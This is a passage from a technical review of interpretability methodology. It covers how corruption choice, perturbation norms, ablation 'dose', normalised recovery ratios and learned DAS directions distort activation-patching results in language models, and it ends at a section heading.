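The location of the corruption matters as much as its type. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", every combination of method and metric missed Name Movers 9.6 and 10.0. When they instead corrupted only the two names in the first clause, most combinations found all three Name Movers, but none found any S-Inhibition Head.

The two experiments trace different information. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes which name the model should copy. If the names in the first clause are changed instead, the model has different names to copy from, so the effects appear in the heads that do the copying. An S-Inhibition Head can't restore the answer by itself in that case, because "Mary" is no longer in the prompt. A claim such as "this head has no effect on IOI" therefore needs to specify which token was corrupted.

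Researchers also choose how much to restore at once. Zhang and Nanda compared patching several neighbouring MLP layers together, as Meng and colleagues did, with patching the same layers one by one and adding up the effects. With noise and probability, as in the original study, the joint peaks were higher:

| Layers patched together | Joint peak divided by summed peak |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
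| 10 | 1.59 |

They suggest this happens because a joint patch stops corrupted information from flowing through the layers in between, and because the layers may together perform a computation that none performs alone. The probability scale could also contribute, since effects that add up in log odds can look synergistic in probability (see the previous section). But the scale can't be the whole explanation, because the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher across the other combinations of metric and corruption as well. A joint effect is an effect of the whole window of layers, and Zhang and Nanda advise trying single layers first.

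### Should effects be divided by the size of the change?

Interventions of the same kind can differ greatly in size. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, studied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is called a latent. To ablate latent f, the researcher subtracts its contribution from the residual stream h:

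h → h − a(f) d(f),

where d(f) is the latent's direction and a(f) is how strongly it is active. The length of the subtracted vector, called the perturbation norm, had a median of 3.60 among the tenth of latents that are active most rarely and 14.76 among the tenth that are active most often.

Noël then compared the effect of ablating the rarest latents in a trained dictionary with that of ablating similarly frequent latents in a random one. The effect was the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the ablation.

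| Measure | Typical ratio, trained to random | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.683 | 0.459 to 0.961 |
| KL divergence per unit of perturbation norm | 1.687 | 1.171 to 2.498 |

The trained latents look worse than random ones in the first row and better in the second, and both results are statistically significant. The two ratios differ by a factor of about 2.5, which suggests that ablating a random latent typically made a change about 2.5 times as large as ablating a trained one.

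Noël recommends reporting the effect per unit of norm instead of the raw effect. The better choice depends on the question. The raw effect is better for measuring how much the model relies on a component, because the size of the component's output is part of its contribution. Suppose one head writes a vector of norm 10 that adds 2 to the logit difference, and another writes a vector of norm 1 that adds 0.2. The heads have equal effects per unit of norm, but removing the first would lower the logit difference by ten times as much.

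Dividing the effect by the size of the change makes more sense when the researcher or the tool sets that size, as with two steering vectors of arbitrary length, or when the question is how sensitive later layers are to a direction. But the norm counts all directions equally, so a component that writes a useful signal along with a large one that later layers ignore will score poorly.

The power of the norm by which an effect should be divided also depends on the metric. Doubling a small change roughly doubles its effect on a logit difference but roughly quadruples the KL divergence, which grows with the square of the change. If the model is equally sensitive to two directions, perturbations with norms of 3.60 and 14.76, a ratio of 4.1, produce KL divergences that differ by a factor of about 17. Dividing each divergence by the norm still leaves a factor of 4.1. If the perturbations in Noël's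 comparison were small enough for this rule to hold, dividing by the squared norm would favour the trained latents even more. Publishing the raw effect together with the norm lets readers make either comparison.

#### The token where the measurement takes place

A latent can be active at dozens or hundreds of tokens in a test corpus. Researchers usually ablate it at the token where it is most active, but which token that is depends on the dictionary. Noël trained six dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B from the same starting point, with one training choice changed in each. For any two of them, 13.9% of the shared latents had their strongest activation at the same token. That is four times the chance rate of 3.5%, but far too low to assume that ablating a shared latent in two dictionaries gives the same measurement.

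Some apparent disagreement between dictionaries arises because their effects are measured at different tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, 7.6% of the variance in effects came from latents behaving differently in different dictionaries. This share fell to about zero when Noël measured all six dictionaries at the same tokens. In Gemma-3-1B, it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, or to 6.3% with another rule for choosing the shared tokens. More test data doesn't help, because it adds more tokens on which the dictionaries can differ.

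The larger problem is the variation within a single latent. In an earlier analysis of Gemma-2-2B, differences between tokens accounted for 67.4% of the variance, and neither the token's position in the text nor the latent's activation explained much of it. So a measurement at one token is a poor estimate of a latent's typical effect. These results cover two models from one family, and the shared-token comparison includes only latents that are active in all six dictionaries at once.

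Besides the effect per unit of norm, Noël asks researchers to report three things:

- the token position, and how many positions they measured per latent
- whether they removed special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a text (including it changed one dictionary's explained variance from 0.863 to −3.5)
- the range of results across reasonable training choices for the dictionary

Noël checked five published papers that ablate single latents. None reported dividing by the size of the change in this way, and only one indicated the position, a single hand-picked token.

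### Ablation as a dose

The norm measures how far an activation moves but ignores whether it moves towards the other answer. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a scale that captures this. Let a(x) be a component's activation on a prompt and a(x′) its activation on a partner prompt with the opposite answer. With m as the midpoint between them and Δ = a(x′) − a(x), replacing the activation with a value v gives a dose of

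λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ.

The dose is +1 if the activation keeps its own value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the partner's value. In the example at the start of this section, m is 3.5 and Δ is −3, so zero ablation has a dose of 2 × 3.5 / (−3), or about −2.3. Zero ablation has a larger effect than the corrupted value because it pushes the component well past the value that supports the wrong answer.

Standard methods do not control the dose. Mean ablation has an average dose of 0 if the reference set contains both answers equally often. But the dose formula divides by Δ, so the dose is large for any pair whose activations barely differ, and its absolute value reached 5.1 in one experiment. Resample ablation from a balanced set gives a dose of about +1, which changes little, or about −1, which is a full swap, with roughly equal probability. Two studies that both resample a component can have quite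 different average doses.

Ahmad and colleagues use this scale to reinterpret self-repair, in which other components seem to compensate for an ablated one. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They set these core neurons to different doses and measured how the contribution of later components changed. Between −1 and +1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

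contribution = baseline + γλ.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, so they worked against the core neurons. One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B lowered the verdict score by about 2.1 in the intact model and raised it by about 1.1 at a dose of −1 (both figures are sums over true and false statements). The straight line suggests that this neuron responds to the core neurons all the time, whereas an ablation at a single dose would make it look like a backup that had switched on.

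Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the results at +½ and −½, depending on the model. Most of the lines stopped fitting beyond −1, where the response levels off, so researchers can't use them to correct a zero ablation with a dose of −2.3. The slope is also a form of interaction. The scale requires a partner prompt and a component that one number can describe. With more than two possible answers, the same replacement can give different doses to different later components.

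#### The final normalisation

Rescaling is a simpler explanation for apparent compensation. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a large component can shrink the stream, and the division then makes the remaining contributions larger. If the size falls from 10 to 9, a component that contributed 1 to the logit difference now contributes 1.11, although its output hasn't changed. Earlier research attributed part of self-repair to this rescaling.

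Ahmad and colleagues reply that rescaling multiplies each contribution by a positive number, so it can't change the contribution's sign. A neuron that lowers the score by 2.1 would lower it by more after magnification, but the neuron in Gemma began to raise it. They also measured the rescaling in three of the four models. For the three neurons they examined, it explained at most 4.5% of the change in contribution, and in half the cases its effect was in the opposite direction to that change.

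The reply is convincing for their own experiment, because swapping the core neurons' values for those of the opposite answer need not shrink the residual stream. But it doesn't extend to ablation in general. They concede that zero ablation and similar deletions do shrink the residual stream, and that researchers who use them should hold the divisor at its clean value as a control.

### States the model never reaches

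A token swap gives the model an ordinary prompt, but the patched run can still contain an unnatural combination of activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural states fill a circle of radius r around the origin. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Patching the second coordinate of (0, r) into (r, 0) produces (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the origin and therefore outside the circle. The same problem arises for nearly any shape other than a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

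Moving a state outside its natural range can be harmless. If the direction in which the state is unusual doesn't affect later layers, the deviation doesn't change the output. But the unusual state may activate a pathway that the model never uses on real text. If that pathway produces the expected answer, the researcher would credit the component with a role it doesn't have.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect false successes, where an intervention works only through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They added hidden pathways to four language models that were inactive on every test prompt unless an intervention activated them. Switching these pathways off showed exactly which successful interventions depended on them. Measuring the distance from a patched state to the nearest natural states, those the model produces without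 intervention, didn't help detect the false successes. On a pronoun task, this measure did worse than chance because false successes tended to be closer to natural states than genuine ones were.

Liu and Chen's test on later layers worked better. They forced neurons there back into their natural ranges and measured how much of the model's decision disappeared. This detected hidden pathways well if the pathways pushed individual neurons outside those ranges, but not reliably if only the combination of values was unnatural. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural ranges. The risk therefore looks small in these models, although the test would miss many unnatural combinations. However, Liu and Chen found suspicious cases in Qwen2.5-7B, where an optimiser had searched for directions to patch.

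#### States the experiment never reaches

Kadu and colleagues turn the problem around and ask which states an experiment fails to visit. Let a be the output of one component and b the output of a later one that depends on it, with b = ka + c. Patching the earlier component moves both values along this line. Patching the later one changes b while a stays at its clean value, a₀. Now suppose the model's output contains the term

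(a − a₀)(b − ka − c).

The first bracket is zero when only the later component is patched, and the second is zero when only the earlier one is. Researchers therefore cannot detect this term by patching one component at a time, though it may matter when both change.

In trained models the relation is less exact, so the term can be detected, though with difficulty. Kadu and colleagues recorded activations in 185 runs of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In 171 of them, the term's mean square was over ten times larger when they patched both places than when they patched one at a time. This shows where an interaction could go undetected, but it doesn't show that one exists.

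To measure it directly, they ran the two missing combinations on the IOI circuit. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference with the S-Inhibition Head's output replaced by u and the Name Mover's by v, where 0 stands for the clean output. They calculated

Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0).

This is zero if changing the other head leaves the Name Mover's effect the same. In the median run, its typical size was 2.62% of the Name Mover's own effect, but the largest deviation within a run had a median of 17.4%. Even when the average is small, a published effect may no longer apply in some individual states. The test also fixes the Name Mover's output, so it doesn't measure how the S-Inhibition Head changes that output.

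Intervention size can also distort comparisons between experiments. Kadu and colleagues' single patches ranged from half a step in the opposite direction to half a step beyond the other prompt's value, but their first joint patches used only that value. In 105 of the 185 runs, joint patching seemed less informative than single patching about at least one possible mechanism. When they used the same range for both, this happened in only 9. They recommend recording the internal states as well as the outputs, and matching the ranges before comparing two kinds of patch. If the ranges can't match exactly, researchers should repeat the comparison using only the states between the two prompts' values.

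## Dividing by a total: normalised effects and when they fail

An increase of 2 in the log odds is hard to judge without knowing how much there was to restore. Researchers therefore often divide the effect of a patch by the total effect:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

In the running example this is (−2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 25%. A recovery of 0 means the patched run scores the same as the corrupted run, and 1 means it scores the same as the clean run. For noising, the two unmodified runs swap places in the formula, and the example gives (1 − 4) / (−4 − 4), or 37.5%. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* averages the recoveries from both directions. In this example the average would be 31%, which would hide the interaction.

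Dividing by the total puts different prompts and models on a scale with the same zero and one. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) normalises because information about the user's identity changes a model's answer a lot on some prompts and hardly at all on others. Multiplying every score by a constant leaves the recovery unchanged, so a model doesn't get a higher recovery just because its logits are larger overall.

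Some researchers divide by the clean score alone. The same patch then scores −2 / 4, or −50%, and the corrupted run itself scores −100%. Zero now means that the two answers are tied. If c is the corrupted score divided by the clean score, then

patched / clean = c + (1 − c) × recovery.

In the example c is −1, which turns 25% into −50%. The two formulas agree for every patch only if the corrupted run scores zero, so readers need to know the corrupted score to convert one result into the other.

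A normalised effect still depends on the choice of output scale. In the earlier comparison of metrics, this formula gave recoveries from 0% to 48% for the same patch. Rios-Sialer and colleagues apply it to three scores on the same 160 pairs of prompts: the logit difference, the log probability of the clean answer and the log probability of the corrupted answer. In the running example, the patch recovers 47% when measured by the log probability of the clean answer but only 2.7% when measured by that of the corrupted answer, whose probability is close to 1 before the patch.

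Even on an agreed scale, recovery is a meaningful share only under three conditions:

- the total effect is well away from zero
- the total effect has the same sign on every prompt
- the total effect stands for the same behaviour in all the studies being compared

### When the total is close to zero

An error of 0.1 in the patched score changes the recovery by about 1 percentage point if the total effect is 8, but by 20 points if the total is 0.5.

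Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, encountered this problem in models that judge whether two passages have the same authors. Each of their 148 test items has a main passage, a second passage by the same authors and a third by other authors. They copied internal states from the run on the second passage into the run on the third, and measured how far the similarity to the main passage recovered. In one model the similarity scores lie close together, so the denominator can be tiny and small changes can produce very large percentages.

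For their main results they switched to "rank recovery", the share of items on which the patched model ranks the same-author passage above the other one, where chance is 0.5. A model that averages all its token vectors before comparing passages reaches 0.75 at layer 10, while two models that compare tokens or pairs of tokens reach it at layers 16 and 15. But they returned to percentages to follow the models through training, because a yes-or-no score for each item was too coarse to show gradual change. They attribute the extreme values in those plots to the instability of the percentage.

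Small totals also make the order of averaging important. Take two prompts:

| | Total effect | Indirect effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Prompt B | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average | 4.25 | 1.5 | 35% or 112.5% |

Dividing the average indirect effect by the average total gives 35%, the ratio of means. Averaging the two recoveries gives 112.5%, the mean of ratios. The ratio of means is itself a weighted average of the recoveries, with each prompt weighted by its total effect, so prompt A counts sixteen times as much as prompt B. It estimates the component's share of all the change in the dataset. The mean of ratios estimates the average share per prompt, which is a reasonable thing to want, but here it mostly reflects a prompt on which there was almost nothing to restore. (A later section gives the measured effect of this choice on the IOI circuit.)

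A total with the wrong sign distorts the results more. If we add a prompt C, on which the corrupted run scores 0.5 higher than the clean run and the patch again adds 1, the recovery on C is −200%, even though the patch raised the score as much as on prompt B. The mean of ratios falls from 112.5% to 8%, while the ratio of means rises from 35% to 50%.

The total sometimes has the wrong sign. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, which averages recoveries prompt by prompt, tested a model on three-digit numbers and found one example in each arrangement of the numbers where the total was zero or negative. One such example in several hundred does little harm if its total is −5, but it could dominate the average if the total is −0.01.

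### When 1 is not a full effect

The same study shows how the reference amount can lose its usual meaning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has to name the larger of two numbers. The clean prompt might contain 60 and 10, and the corrupted prompt 3 and 10. The model passes on the position of the larger number, not its value, so a successful patch from the clean run makes it answer 3, the first number in the corrupted prompt, instead of 60.

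The researchers therefore score all three runs by the logit of 3 minus the logit of 10. On the clean prompt, 3 is not a possible answer, and the clean score can be negative. Suppose the scores are −12 in the corrupted run, −1 in the clean run and +6 after the patch. The recovery is then 18 / 11, or 164%, which doesn't indicate an error. The researchers call their measure "position recovery" and say the denominator, which averages 10 to 13 logits, provides only a rough scale. Dividing by the clean score alone would be worse, since 6 / (−1) is −600%.

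Other studies use a different reference. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* divides by the gain from a much larger patch, and notes that values above 1 are possible because that gain is not an upper limit. An 80% recovery on this measure is not directly comparable with an 80% recovery of the gap between two prompts, because the denominators differ.

### Below zero and above one

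A negative recovery usually means that the patch moved the score away from the clean run, which is informative if the total has the normal sign. For example, restoring a Negative Name Mover Head should make the correct name less likely.

Values above 1 can be equally genuine. Suppose that a helpful component contributes 10 to the difference between the two runs and a harmful one contributes −2, for a total of 8. Without interaction, restoring the helpful component alone recovers 125%, and restoring the harmful one recovers −25%. Patching entire states can also overshoot if other states still carry the corrupted prompt. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports recoveries of 120.3% and 121.7% from whole states at two token positions in one model. (Directions that researchers find by training can score higher still, as the next section explains.)

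But a value above 1 can also come from a mistake. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* found recoveries of about 1 or more at every layer of StableLM-2, even the earliest, and 1.38 on control questions. This happened because the software read the saved states from the wrong place and inserted nearly finished results at every layer. The paper leaves this model out of its causal conclusion. For Mistral 7B, it reports a mean recovery of 0.32 on one class of questions, with a spread of ±0.96. If the spread is a standard deviation, some values must lie outside 0 to 1, because values within that range can't have a standard deviation above 0.5.

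Some patches have a known correct result, so they are useful for checking an implementation. If a researcher replaces every state at one layer with its clean-run counterpart, nothing from the corrupted prompt reaches the later layers, and recovery must be 1. Kulumba and colleagues describe such a patch but report low recovery in early layers. Their paired passages differ in length by up to five tokens, which seems too little to explain the low recovery, so their code probably patches less than they describe.

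#### Clipping

Some papers clip every value to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping would have changed StableLM-2's 1.38 to 1, hiding the fact that it exceeded the normal range. It also biases averages upwards when effects are weak. For example, recoveries of −30% and +30% average 0%, but after clipping they average 15%.

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* measures the distance between output distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a symmetric relative of KL divergence. If D is the distance between the runs with and without the user's identity, a patch into the run without it scores

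1 − JSD(patched run, identity run) / (D + 0.005),

clipped to between 0 and 1. The paper says that values above 1 would mean that the patch had overshot. But a divergence can't be negative, so the score can't exceed 1, and overshooting lowers it.

The constant 0.005 prevents division by very small numbers, but it also gives a nonzero score to a patch that changes nothing. Such a patch leaves the divergence at D, so its score is 0.005 / (D + 0.005) instead of 0. This is 1% if D is 0.5, 9% if D is 0.05, and 50% if D is 0.005. A patch that does nothing therefore scores highest on the prompts where identity matters least.

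### The proportion mediated

Epidemiologists and psychologists have long used the same ratio, the indirect effect divided by the total effect, and call it the "proportion mediated". In the earlier drug example, aspirin mediates 20% of the benefit when the numerator is the pure indirect effect and 40% when it is the natural indirect effect.

Rijnhart, Lamp and colleagues (2021), in *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, reviewed 174 epidemiological studies and found that 65 reported a proportion mediated. They warn of three problems with this measure. An earlier simulation study found the proportion unstable in samples of fewer than 500 participants, and 21 of the 65 studies had samples that small. The proportion can fall below 0 or rise above 1 when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. It can also be large when both effects are too small to matter. In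 these situations, they say, reporting the indirect effect with a confidence interval may be enough.

In *Parents and Children During the COVID-19 Lockdown*, opposing direct and indirect effects of −0.18 and 0.20 leave a total of 0.02, so the proportion mediated would be 1,000%. Odediran and Obeng-Gyasi (2026) give an example of small effects in *Estimand Alignment and Implementation Sensitivity in Causal Mediation Analysis of Environmental Mixtures*. They estimated that 38.1% of a pollutant mixture's effect on a liver enzyme passed through diet, even though the indirect effect was close to zero. They consider the indirect and total effects, with their intervals, easier to interpret than the ratio. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* also found implausible proportions in simulations where the true total effect was zero.

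One response is to calculate the ratio only when all the effects have the same sign, as the statistical software *manymome* does. This is probably too strict, because opposite signs cause trouble mainly when they leave a small total. In *The double-edged sword effect of AI technological disruption awareness*, two indirect effects of 0.093 and −0.088 nearly cancel, but a large direct effect keeps the total at 0.347. The two pathways amount to 26.8% and −25.5% of that total, and both figures are easy to interpret. Applied to language models, the same-sign rule would prevent researchers from calculating recovery for any task with a harmful component, including IOI.

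The medical evidence doesn't fully apply to language models. Rijnhart and colleagues point out that nobody can observe the same person with and without a treatment at the same time, so researchers can only estimate average effects across a population. With a language model, researchers can run every prompt in every condition. This removes much of the random error behind the 500-participant warning, so that threshold has no direct equivalent for prompts. But it also lets researchers calculate a separate ratio for each prompt and average them, and this mean of ratios is the version most sensitive to small denominators.

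### What each remedy costs

The ratio of means avoids dividing by any single prompt's total. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* uses it with a bootstrap interval, resampling its 64 prompts 2,000 times and recalculating both means each time. The two means have to come from the same resampled prompts because strong prompts tend to raise both.

The bootstrap is not always enough. The researchers behind *The effect of low childhood income on self-harm in young adulthood* found that the ratio was unstable within individual bootstrap samples, so they averaged both effects over all the samples before dividing. They got similar intervals from Fieller's theorem, a standard method for ratios. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) uses this theorem to compare chatbot users in a test group and a control group. With N as the average indirect effect, T as the average total, and s(N)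 and s(T) as their standard errors, the 95% interval contains every ratio r for which

(N − rT)² ≤ 1.96² × (s(N)² + r² s(T)²).

This version assumes that the two averages are independent, which is reasonable for separate groups of users. In patching, both averages come from the same prompts, so the bracket on the right also needs the term −2r × cov(N, T), where cov(N, T) is the covariance of the two averages.

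Leaving out that term, suppose N is 2 with a standard error of 0.3, and T is 8 with a standard error of 0.4. The interval runs from 17% to 33%. If N is instead 1 and T is 0.5, with the same standard errors, the "interval" consists of all values above 55% and all values below −329%. This is correct, absurd as it looks, because the data don't establish whether the total is positive or negative and so can't determine the share.

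Prompts with small totals barely affect the ratio of means, so a component that matters only on those prompts will look unimportant.

Another remedy is to exclude prompts with small totals. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) calculates its score only where the unpatched difference exceeds a preset threshold. Kumaran and colleagues patch only trials on which the model was highly confident, because the others are already near the floor and corruption can't lower them much. Both choices are sensible, but they change which cases the result describes. In the two-prompt example, requiring a total of at least 1 removes prompt B and gives a recovery of 25%, compared with 35% and 112.5% for the full set. Readers need to know the threshold and how many prompts it removed.

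A threshold can also be too low to help. Niu and colleagues check that no denominator in their chart-reading study is smaller than 0.000001. This rules out division by zero, but a denominator of 0.01 would pass, and a change of 0.1 would then count as 1,000%. They also keep only pairs of charts that have different correct answers, both of which the model gets right, so the score should be positive on the original chart and negative on the altered one. This filter gives more protection because it practically guarantees that the denominator has the right sign, but the denominator can still be small.

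Ranks avoid the denominator but discard the size of the effect. A patch that barely puts the right passage ahead gets the same rank recovery as one that restores the whole gap.

Reporting the raw numerator and denominator loses the least information. Readers can calculate the ratio of means from the two averages, though they need the figures for each prompt to calculate the mean of ratios. However, raw effects lack a common scale. Kulumba and colleagues also report raw changes in similarity, which are about ten times smaller in the model that averages its token vectors than in the model that compares individual tokens. By the published formulas, the first model's score is a single cosine, which can't exceed 1, while the second model's score is the sum of about 130 cosines, one per token. Unless the code divides by the number of tokens, much of the difference may come from the units.

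For most patching studies, it seems best to report the two raw averages and the ratio of means with its interval. The mean of ratios is worth adding when no total is close to zero.

### Can recovery compare different models?

Normalising removes differences in units between models, but it also makes the result depend on how well each model does the task. Suppose an attention head in a strong model and one in a weak model each add 1 to the logit difference. If the total effect is 8 in the strong model and 2 in the weak one, the heads recover 12.5% and 50% of it respectively. A reader could conclude that the weak model concentrates the task in one head, when the percentage may be higher only because the model does the task badly.

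The choice between shares and raw effects can reverse a comparison. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* adds a steering vector to two models and publishes the reference gains, so readers can recover the raw effects:

| Model | Reference gain in log odds | Share from steering | Raw effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 4.41 | 54% | 2.40 |
| Llama | 2.64 | 82% | 2.18 |

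Steering looks much more effective in Llama when the effect is expressed as a share of the total, but the raw effect is slightly larger in Qwen. Neither column supports a general claim about the two models, because Qwen was changing verbs from present to past tense while Llama was translating English into Spanish.

Comparing models on the same prompts helps. Niu and colleagues use the same 500 examples per condition for two models, all of which both models solve, but this limits the results to fairly easy examples. When they changed the scale of a chart's axis, for instance, Qwen2.5-VL answered both versions correctly in only 72% of cases and InternVL3.5 in 85%. Adding a weaker third model would shrink the shared set further and could change the recoveries of the first two. If each model instead keeps its own solved examples, the recoveries describe different sets. On their hardest items,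 Kulumba and colleagues could use 28 of 50 for one model and 33 for another.

The patched components also have to be comparable across models. When Niu and colleagues restored the region around the top of a bar whose height they had changed, recovery was 78% in Qwen2.5-VL and 94% in InternVL3.5. But Qwen2.5-VL divides the image into a grid of 48 × 48 tokens and InternVL3.5 into 16 × 16, so each patched token covers a smaller area in Qwen2.5-VL. Enlarging each patched token in Qwen2.5-VL to its 3 × 3 block, which matches the coarser grid, raised its recovery to 91%, so most of the apparent difference between the models came from patch size. The same problem arises with language alone, since one layer is 1/12 of the layers in GPT-2 small but 1/36 of those in the Qwen model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied.

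Comparisons within each model can be more reliable. In the same experiment, restoring the top of the bar recovered 46 percentage points more than restoring its unchanged body in Qwen2.5-VL, and 45 points more in InternVL3.5, even before correcting for the grid.

At the other extreme, a score can reach its maximum too easily. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* searches over layers and positions and takes the highest clipped score for each prompt. It reports an average of 1.000 for each of seven models or training stages, based on four or eight prompts each. The paper presents this as evidence that a strong causal route exists in each model. These averages can't show that the routes are equally strong, because the ceiling hides any differences between the models.

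## Learned directions that score higher than the whole state

Most of the patches so far copy a whole activation, such as a head's output or the residual stream at one token. A subspace intervention copies only part of one. If h is the state in the corrupted run, h′ the state in the clean run and d a direction of length 1, patching along d gives

h + ((h′ − h) · d) d.

The dot product measures how far the clean and corrupted states differ along d. The patched state has the clean state's value along d and the corrupted state's value in every direction orthogonal to d.

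Researchers learn directions because a concept may not have a neuron of its own. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tiny network that computes "p and q". It answers "true" when its output is above zero, and it is right on every input. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes p with q. Suppose a researcher runs the network on p = 0, q = 1, but replaces the first neuron's value with its value from p = 1, q = 1. If that neuron stood for p, the answer would become "true", but the output is −0.26, so the network still answers "false". Undoing the rotation gives a coordinate that equals p exactly, and swapping that coordinate instead gives an output of +0.08, or "true".

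Nobody knows the right rotation in a language model, so Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to adjust the direction until patches along it produce the answers that a hypothesis predicts. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends DAS to also learn how many directions to copy. In both methods, the researcher trains the direction on the output of the patch and then often reports that same output, on new prompts, as the size of the effect.

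### How a part can exceed the whole

Trained directions often score higher than the state that contains them. Tigges and colleagues (2024) trained a single direction for sentiment in Pythia-1.4b. Patching it at every position of one layer recovered 109.8% of the logit difference, whereas patching the whole layer always recovers exactly 100%. If recovery measures how much of a behaviour passes through a site, this result seems to imply that the direction carries more of the behaviour than the whole layer does.

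In *Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026), Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how a learned direction can score higher than the whole state. A small change v in the state changes the log odds by about w · v, where w is the gradient of the log odds. Replacing the whole state h with h′ changes it by Δ = h′ − h, so the effect is about w · Δ. If we split Δ into perpendicular parts, their effects add up to w · Δ. One part's effect is therefore larger than the total exactly when the combined effect of the other parts is negative.

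Their smallest example has two dimensions, with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The trained direction lies halfway between the two, at 22.5 degrees from each:

| What the patch copies | Change in the state | Effect on the log odds |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The part along the trained direction | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The rest | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The two prompts have the same second coordinate. The partial patch still moves it because the trained direction is tilted, which changes the output. Copying the rest of the state as well returns that coordinate to its original value.

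The possible excess depends on the angle θ between Δ and w. When every pair of prompts shares the same w, the largest effect of a single direction, as a multiple of the whole-state effect, is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ).

The formula gives 1.207 at 45 degrees and 1.5 at 60 degrees. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees just before the output on tasks with two possible answers, and the formula gives about 3.3 for that angle. So in most models and tasks, some direction can score much higher than the whole state, and training that rewards larger effects will lead to such a direction.

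### Changing only the objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions on 90 tasks in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They measured each effect in log odds and divided it by the total effect. For comparison, they copied the whole state at the same place, which requires no training. At the last state before the output, copying the whole state produces exactly the total effect.

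DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, a loss that falls whenever the clean answer becomes more probable, so larger effects keep lowering it even after the patched run has matched the clean one. In the paper's running example, a movie review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the trained direction had 3.0 times the total effect. Across all models and tasks, some direction could be shown to exceed the total effect in 1,124 cases, and DAS exceeded it in 1,096 of them.

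They then trained from the same starting directions with a squared error that penalises any deviation from the total effect. The median result was within 3.0% of the total. This is expected because the loss targets the total effect, and it doesn't prove that the direction represents the concept. But the comparison shows that the same model, data and search method can produce an effect about one or three times the total effect, depending on the loss.

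The total effect is the wrong training target inside the network, because the state at a single word and layer usually carries only part of it. In six smaller models, DAS trained with cross-entropy significantly exceeded the effect of whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 places. DAS trained with squared error to match the total effect also exceeded the whole-state effect, by a median of 0.09 times the total effect. When it was trained to match the whole-state effect at each place instead, its result was close to that effect.

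Much of the excess inside the network comes from attention. Copying the whole layer 10 state of the word "cherished" in the movie review has an effect of 0.09 times the total, while copying only the DAS direction has an effect of 0.86 times the total. On half of the prompt pairs, copying the direction makes the last token attend more to "cherished", which copying the whole state doesn't do. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention patterns fixed, 89% of the direction's effect disappeared.

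### Rereading two published results

CausalGym, a benchmark by Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), ranks seven methods for finding directions on 29 grammatical tasks. For each method, it takes the highest log-odds effect in each layer and averages these over layers. DAS ranks first and scores a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as whole-state patching, depending on model size.

DAS might score higher because it found a better place in the sentence. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked this by rebuilding the maps in six models and patching the whole state at the places where DAS scored highest. The effects there were about as large as the best whole-state effects anywhere in the layer, so almost all of DAS's lead came from exceeding the whole-state effect at the same places.

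They also found that the released code swaps two lists of token positions, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. On those tasks, in the five smallest models, correcting the code raised the score for the difference between the two classes' mean states from 0.58–0.78 to 0.96–0.98 of the whole-state score. Retrained DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times the whole-state score. Ranking by effect size puts the method optimized for large effects first, so it can't show which method locates concepts best. A score close to 1 wouldn't show that either, since whole-state patching scores 1 by definition and isolates nothing within the state.

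As a control, CausalGym subtracts each method's score on a task with arbitrary labels from its score on the real task. By this measure, DAS beat whole-state patching on the median task only in the two smallest of nine models.

The sentiment result is a weak example of the puzzle. Rerunning the original code on Pythia-1.4b gave 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4% that accounts for picking the best layer, so the published 109.8% is not reliably above 100%. The code also trains the direction only at the adjective but patches it at every position, so the direction was never optimized for the patch that produced the score. Of seven models, only Pythia-410m came close to scoring clearly above 100%. It scored 198.8%, and its interval includes 100% only because of a correction for the small number of test prompts.

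### Dormant pathways and the reply

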